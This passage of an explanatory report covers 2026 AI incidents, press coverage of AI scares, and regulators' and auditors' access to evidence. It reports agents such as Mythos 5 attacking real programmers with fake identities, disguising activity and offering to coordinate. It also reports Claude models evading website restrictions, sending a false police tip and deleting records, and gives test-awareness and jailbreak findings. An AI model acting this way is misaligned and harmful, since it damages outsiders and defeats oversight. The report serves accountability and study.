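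UK AISI initially said that its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", while noting that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. By October it was saying more firmly, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), that the incident had caused no real-world harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance.

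The finding of no harm does not apply to Anthropic's incidents. Its models gained unauthorised access to companies' systems and, according to its September assessment, Opus 4.7 also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The effects of the malicious software package seem to have been more limited, since Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new packages.

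In September, Anthropic said that in its own incidents Claude had stayed within its assigned task and never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. UK AISI's incident was worse on concealment and coordination, since agents there disguised earlier activity and offered to cooperate. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 October, examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model's conduct towards the maintainer as "a severe form of dishonesty".

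### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Some misbehaviour occurred outside hacking exercises. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model than Mythos 5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

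The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the incidents' overall impact as minimal. Anthropic still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A false tip is far less dangerous than a break-in, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders without exceptional hacking skills or an instruction to attack something.

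### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a permitted target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
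|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring, since a model that does not attack because it cannot open an email account may attack once it can open one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later and more capable models, attacked more often than GPT-5.5. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the information it was receiving was fabricated.

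The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic's evidence that alignment training reduces biased reasoning supports the training explanation. But the newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

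Anthropic's own replication used a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's challenges, however, the two newer models had rates of 1 per cent or less.

The two sets of figures measure different actions in different situations, so they do not contradict each other. Mythos 5 behaved worst in both, but together they show how much a model's apparent safety depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same to a real company. A record of good behaviour on real tasks would be better evidence, as long as somebody checks it more thoroughly than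 Anthropic had checked its outside tests before July.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic gives no percentages for "very low" and "low", but the method in its April update helps explain why the incidents led it to move from one rating to the other by September. For a model to cause harm in one of the ways Anthropic considered, it has to attempt the harmful action and then succeed despite monitoring and security. The risk is therefore

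P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent and the chance that it succeeds is 5 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If new evidence doubles both estimates, the risk rises to 0.4 per cent, which many people would still call low.

The incidents were reason to raise both estimates. Models had taken harmful actions over long periods to complete a task, and these actions were more severe than Anthropic had previously observed. Monitoring had also missed them for months. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its outside evaluations, and only afterwards. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either. The incidents are less direct evidence about the danger that the April rating covered, because Anthropic monitored its staff's use of models more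 closely than it monitored outside evaluations.

None of the incidents matches the kinds of catastrophe that Anthropic considered in April. The models were trying to win hacking exercises, and there is no evidence that they were undermining safety research or trying to escape the company's control. So the incidents do not prove that the rating for Mythos Preview was wrong.

These incidents weaken part of the reasoning behind the low-risk ratings. Anthropic had argued that its earlier models showed no warning signs of hidden, dangerous goals after release. By then, an early version of Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Mythos Preview, had attacked outside systems in the January test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The attack was not a sign of a hidden goal, since that model too was pursuing its assigned exercise. But a serious incident went unnoticed for seven months,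 which makes a lack of known warning signs less reassuring.

Anthropic was also too optimistic about the behaviour it had already seen. In April, it did not think Mythos Preview's willingness to misbehave on hard tasks significantly increased the risk of serious harm. In September, it said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known problems could be.

Anyone who took the "very low" risk rating to mean that Anthropic's models were unlikely to harm outsiders was falsely reassured, although the April update had stated the rating's narrower scope. The new rating can be misread in the same way, because a model may be very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe and still be fairly likely to attack a stranger's software when a difficult task gives it a reason to.

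## How journalists report AI behaviour, and alarms that did not hold up

Most people learn about risk ratings and incident reports from news stories rather than reading them, and those stories depend on the evidence the reporter had. Company posts and system cards are usually reliable about what the company did, but the company decided what to measure. A reporter who quotes a single figure from them can omit the conditions attached to it, as happened in some retellings of the blackmail scenario. Screenshots show only what somebody chose to share, and they are occasionally faked. A conference talk has a named speaker whose rank is known, but often there are no records to check. Reporters who test a chatbot themselves know exactly what they typed, but if they keep pressing until it misbehaves, they learn only that misbehaviour is possible.

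### What researchers have measured in the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts 12,385 articles from six countries by the kinds of risk they cover. It places 20.1 per cent of its 7,983 American articles in the category of AI system safety, failures and limitations. That category is broad enough to include both a chatbot that gets train times wrong and a model that attacks a stranger's software.

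Journalists write about loss of control over AI less than the headlines in this section might suggest. In the worldwide sample of *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), 50.6 per cent of the articles concerned risks to society and 7.24 per cent concerned existential risks. Outlets on the left and right fringes reported on AI risks more than those near the centre.

The tone of AI news differs by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) uses software to classify the narratives in articles about AI, and finds that North American news stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that, before chatbots, coverage focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on ethics or governance.

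These studies count topics and tones, but a story with a cautious tone may still be accurate. To find out whether the press exaggerates, researchers would have to sample stories about particular incidents and compare each claim with the log or report behind it. Nobody seems to have done this for AI misbehaviour. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and the best-known false alarms are well known partly because somebody debunked them. These cases show how errors arise and spread, but they can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

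### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017, Facebook's AI researchers described training chatbots to bargain with each other. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) covered the work that month without alarm and explained that the researchers had adjusted the model when the bots drifted away from English.

At the end of July, news outlets reported the same facts as alarming. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) cites another headline, which claimed that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

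Nobody had panicked about the bots. The researcher Mike Lewis told The Independent that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", and bots that traded phrases such as "balls have zero to" did not serve that purpose. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, the researchers reprogrammed the bots rather than shutting the project down, and the bots were never a feature for Facebook's users.

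Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, was quick to criticise the coverage publicly, on 31 July, and The Register debunked it the next day. Facebook itself issued no statement. Four years later, people were still sharing the original story beside pictures of sinister robots, though on a small scale. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) reported hundreds of interactions with such posts.

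The scare about a secret language also drew attention away from a more interesting result. The bots had learned to feign interest in an item so that giving it up later would look like a sacrifice. This is relevant to alignment because the bots learned a small deception while training to get good deals. None of the viral headlines that The Logical Indian collected mentioned this result.

### The drone that never flew

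The next false alarm came from a much better source, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, he described a simulated drone that hunted missile sites while a human gave the final order to fire. According to PolitiFact's summary of the talk, the drone had learned in training to prefer destroying missiles, so it attacked the operator who told it not to. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

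The society published this account on its website, and a screenshot spread on social media. In a notice added on 2 June, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment (quoted in Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the simulation and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

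That defence has some merit as an argument about training. A system that earns points for destroying targets and loses none for attacking the person who can stop it may score higher by attacking that person. But the argument assumes a badly designed reward, and only a real test could have shown that anyone had built such a system or that it would find this strategy.

Reporters had repeated a named official's account from the host organisation's website, so ordinary caution about anonymous rumours would not have prevented the error. Asking for the date of the test or a written report might have. Several outlets corrected their stories prominently. The War Zone added an update, and PC Gamer rewrote its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, although the page's web address still describes the drone killing its operator. Those corrections reached people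 who opened the articles, but on 5 June PolitiFact was still checking Instagram posts that presented the simulation as real.

### Moltbook and the missing authors

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

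The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each, and that people could easily post as agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots showed posts that came from human marketing accounts or did not exist. Fortune (2026) carried Wiz's findings on 2 February, less than a week after the site opened, so this correction reached a large outlet while the story was still new.

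Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But a person can operate a bot without writing its posts, and the site kept no reliable record of who had written what. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting alone from those a person was steering. Agents on Moltbook typically wake on a fixed schedule, so Li reasoned that evenly spaced posts suggest an agent acting alone and uneven ones suggest a person stepping in. An account's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1).

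The first figure is probably too low. An agent that wakes on schedule also decides each time whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each waking, its expected score is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes would score about 0.71 and fall into the ambiguous middle group, even with no human involved. It would have to post more than three quarters of the time to count as autonomous. Posting only some of the times it wakes cannot explain most scores above 1, but a changed schedule, a long outage or human prompting could.

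Li tries to validate the method using an outage in which the site went offline after a security breach and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that regular accounts did, so the outage does not show whether the classification works.

Li's claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" therefore goes further than the evidence supports. Of six viral themes, three first appeared on accounts with irregular timing, and none on an account with clearly regular timing. The manifestos against humanity first appeared on an account whose timing was ambiguous. Li attributes them to people largely because their share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the outage. But the phrase "my human" also became almost four times rarer, and Li traces that phrase to suggestions in the site's instructions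 to agents.

Less direct human influence is well established. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had configured their agents and given them varying amounts of guidance or source material. Most ideas that seemed to spread from agent to agent did not actually do so. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines about 2,000 posts with wording such as "you must share" and reports that one or a few agents produced nearly all the posts in each cluster, and that the idea stopped appearing when those agents stopped posting it.

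It is still unknown how many of Moltbook's posts were typed by people. The alarm failed for other reasons: the owners had shaped the agents, some of the most shocking screenshots were misleading, and the manifestos made up fewer than one post in 200 even at their peak.

### Whether Mythos 5 "went rogue"

The 2017 and 2023 alarms described events that had not happened, whereas the dispute in August 2026 was about what to call real events. UK AISI disclosed that agents in its hacking test had acted against real people, and asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" because its own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

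Only some outlets kept that context. The subheading of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) credits the institute with saying that Anthropic and OpenAI models "went rogue", but UK AISI's post never uses the word "rogue". iTnews reported that Mythos 5 had "targeted real developers" and mentioned the missing safety filters directly below the headline. CIR Magazine's headline, *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, was more neutral. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the responsibility on the testers, describing the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies".

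"Went rogue" is accurate if it means that the agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to invent people and use them to pressure a programmer. But the phrase also suggests that a machine has escaped control or taken up its own aims, and neither happened. UK AISI had given the agents internet access, they did not break out of the test environment, and they were trying to solve their assigned task. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, objected to the phrase on these grounds.

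The security expert Bruce Schneier also used the word "rogue" in the title of a blog post, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A reader commented that the agents were "ruthlessly optimizing the math we gave them inside an underspecified environment". UK AISI's later replays partly support this comment. Mythos 5 usually held back when explicitly told not to attack, but without that instruction it attacked even when told that the programmer was a real bystander. UK AISI had left such instructions out because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed them. Vague instructions help to explain the attack, but a well-aligned model would have held back without an explicit instruction.

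"Went rogue" is thus a fair description of what Mythos 5 did, though a poor explanation of why. Dunton's subheading is less fair to OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, both in a single run. It also omits that 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions. The iTnews headline included the most important condition despite the limited space.

### Wrong answers about voting

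Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, journalists had far more evidence to draw on than a handful of transcripts. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

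NPR reported that figure on 2 November. It is accurate, but the same study includes less alarming ones. Only 5.9 per cent of the voting answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, and 5.1 per cent of answers across all questions had a clear factual error. An earlier test by another group shows how much a headline can depend on the choice of measure. In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error.

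Results also differed widely between the services in this average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, Anthropic objected that some of the testing was done through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar.

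Companies have raised this objection before. After a similar test in 2024, a Meta spokesman called the results "meaningless" because they did not match what people normally see, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS. The chatbot and the developer interface can differ. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and perhaps to the developer interface later. The objection was therefore reasonable in 2026, and the testers' comparison was the right way to answer it. Publishing the paired answers would let others check the comparison.

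Even if Anthropic is right, the overall finding holds. If each of the seven services supplied the same number of answers, leaving out Claude would lower the error rate from 13.9 to about 10.7 per cent.

NPR's reporters also ran their own trial, which supports a narrower conclusion. They posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. OpenAI complained that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and was not typical of how voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 per cent of Claude's US conversations in one September week.

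Both companies are right that a few conversations with invented voters cannot show how often real voters receive such lists. But an ordinary voter might mention being in a hurry, and if that is enough to overcome a refusal, it would not take a determined reporter to do it.

### Coverage that reassures too much

Claude's election answers had received good publicity earlier. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic described a test with more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". AI Productivity, a small site about AI tools, repeated the figures in a passage on how Claude handles election questions.

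These figures measure how often Claude looked something up, not whether it found the right page or read it correctly. A voter could easily take 95 per cent to mean that the answers were nearly always right. The October test, in which a third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, suggests that such a voter would have been falsely reassured. It does not prove Anthropic's figures wrong, because the tests differed in their questions and the October one partly used the developer interface. The reporter's mistake was to leave out accuracy, and asking Anthropic how many of the answers were correct would have exposed the gap.

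One small site is weak evidence about the press in general, and reassuring stories are harder to study because they seldom attract fact-checkers. They can also go uncorrected for longer. The Royal Aeronautical Society corrected the drone story within days of its spread, whereas about five years passed before The New York Times reported how Tesla had made its 2016 self-driving video. The Air Force had every reason to deny the striking claim in the drone story, while Tesla was pleased with its video and employed the people who knew about the failed runs.

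## How regulators judge AI systems

Regulators can demand evidence that journalists can only request. However, the main regulatory arrangements in December 2026 differ in how much of that evidence officials can check, and in whether officials ask how a model behaves or only what it can do.

### What officials can inspect

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | What stays hidden |
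|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The European Commission's AI Office | Much of the safety report, from the public |
| Testing by UK AISI | The institute, with access that the developer grants | The institute's own staff | Whatever the developer withholds, and unpublished results |
| Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The developer and CAISI | CAISI's staff | Results that neither side publishes |
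| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | Developers supply models and federal agencies test them | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | The test, the threshold and the framework itself |

Only the EU arrangement is based on general legal duties. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

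The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must consider loss of control and tendencies such as deceiving people or departing from what humans intend, so the assessment covers alignment. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission can demand documents, appoint its own experts and obtain access to the model, including its source code. But it starts from the developer's report, so officials may have no reason to use those powers if the developer missed a problem or left it out.

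UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI run their own tests, so they depend less on a developer's description of its system. However, they test by agreement with the developer, and the developer can limit what they see. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every leading company.

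The June 2026 framework comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This section of the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. The order also directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered". According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of that assessment and may never learn its result. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had finished the framework but did not plan to publish it.

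*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the government test a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. That may be right for hacking, where officials need to know what a model could do if misused. But a model's hacking skill doesn't show how well aligned it is, and even a model that is bad at hacking may deceive its users. The Congressional Research Service sees President Trump's order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security.

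### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to require Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

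The department's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The department's authority is also doubtful, according to the essay, because a person who sends a prompt to a model never receives the model itself.

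Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make its products available again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

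This comparison served as a control for Amazon's demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the report showed that Fable 5's safeguards had missed something they were set to block, but did not show that the model had made attackers more capable. The government could still have reasoned that people who had found one gap might find a worse one. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose the kind of national security risk that would justify intervention in other technologies. But Anthropic said that government testers, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

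On 26 June the department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

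Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier cannot fully explain the reversal. Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The department has not published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to the test results or the promises.

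The public record concerns what people could make the model do. It contains no claim that the model had acted against its users or pursued aims of its own, so alignment does not seem to have been at issue. Mythos 5 was restored first, though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials mainly cared about who was using it. Four weeks after the models returned, UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked a real programmer's project. The June review did not look for that kind of behaviour, so the restored access did not show that the model was well behaved.

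Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but argues that it made the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI may have complied willingly, but it had just seen how the order affected a competitor.

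### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Regulators can also get incomplete answers when they ask how a system behaved. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact.

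The day after the crash, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and played them a video of it. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the car's first stop, while Cruise said it had shown everything. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly. Cruise's representatives knew the car had dragged a pedestrian after first stopping, but did not mention it because they had planned to let the video show it. The firm found no proof that they had set out to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

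The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Other authorities later took action as well.

| Authority | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty for withholding information about the crash |
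| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine under an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report |

These payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

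For ten days, the DMV judged the Cruise car on evidence that left out its worst behaviour. The complete recording existed from the start, so the DMV needed its own copy rather than better science. But full access to Cruise's recordings before the crash would probably not have revealed the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent, and at the lower rate it is about 5 per cent. A clean record over that distance would therefore have been weak evidence that the software handled such crashes properly.

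### Subpoenas and hired auditors

Regulators can use subpoenas to obtain documents that a company would not choose to show. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

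The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law. But the FTC's power over deceptive practices is unusually well suited to false reassurance. To show deception, its lawyers would compare what a company told customers about safety with how its product behaved, and internal records could show what the company knew at the time. The agency would find it harder to catch a company that believed its own favourable tests and described them accurately.

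The White House has asked companies to hire their own auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have held a meeting of independent board members by then to review compliance.

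The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has examined a model. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Customers who hear only that a model "has an external auditor" learn almost nothing about how it behaves.

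### What an auditor would have to see

An auditor who receives a finished safety report can check whether its conclusions follow from its figures. To tell whether the report is falsely reassuring, the auditor also needs the material the company selected those figures from, including abandoned tests, excluded runs and warnings from staff. For example, before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the update scored well, but testers had expressed doubts in their comments.

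Reading a random sample of transcripts would often miss rare but serious behaviour. Only six of the 141,006 cybersecurity runs that Anthropic reviewed in July had led to break-ins. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one of the six. The chance of missing all six when reading a fraction x of the runs is about (1 − x)⁶, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires

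x = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

The auditor would have to read about 55,000 runs. In practice, this means searching the entire record with an automated tool that the auditor controls, then reading what it flags. The auditor should also insert known examples of misconduct to find out how many the tool misses.

Audit results also depend on which version of the system is tested. An audit of Fable 5 alone, for example, would mostly show how well its classifiers blocked harmful requests. The auditor should test the model without those filters, to learn how the model itself responds, and then test the product that people use. Developers often change models and instructions, so the findings need an expiry date or a rule about which updates require a new test.

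Models can often recognise tests, so auditors also need training records to see whether the company trained the model on similar scenarios. They also need enough access to the model's internals to check whether it behaves differently when researchers suppress its signs of test awareness. Records from real use would be the best complement, but they contain customers' private conversations and business secrets, so auditors might have to work inside the company's systems and take away only statistics and redacted examples.

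An auditor's access achieves little if the company can veto the conclusions. The auditor needs the right to tell a regulator about refused requests and unresolved disagreements. Otherwise the public cannot tell whether the auditor found no problems or never saw the relevant records.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that advanced AI can be developed and released under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Both can be true, because verifying that a company followed a procedure, such as monitoring every agent's actions, is much easier than verifying that a model is aligned.

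### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated AI tools that score or screen job candidates. An employer who uses one must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The main result is the impact ratio:

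impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, though other laws forbid discrimination. The audit does not have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

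Even on sex and race, the published figure may not describe what happened at a particular employer, because auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at a large company, but 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a small one. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the small company. Across both companies, the tool selected 550 of 1,100 men and 525 of 1,100 women, a ratio of 0.95. The small company could publish 0.95 as its audit result.

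Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

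Employers with poor audit results have a reason not to publish them, because the figures could help a rejected candidate sue. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, so favourable audits are weak evidence about tools without published audits.

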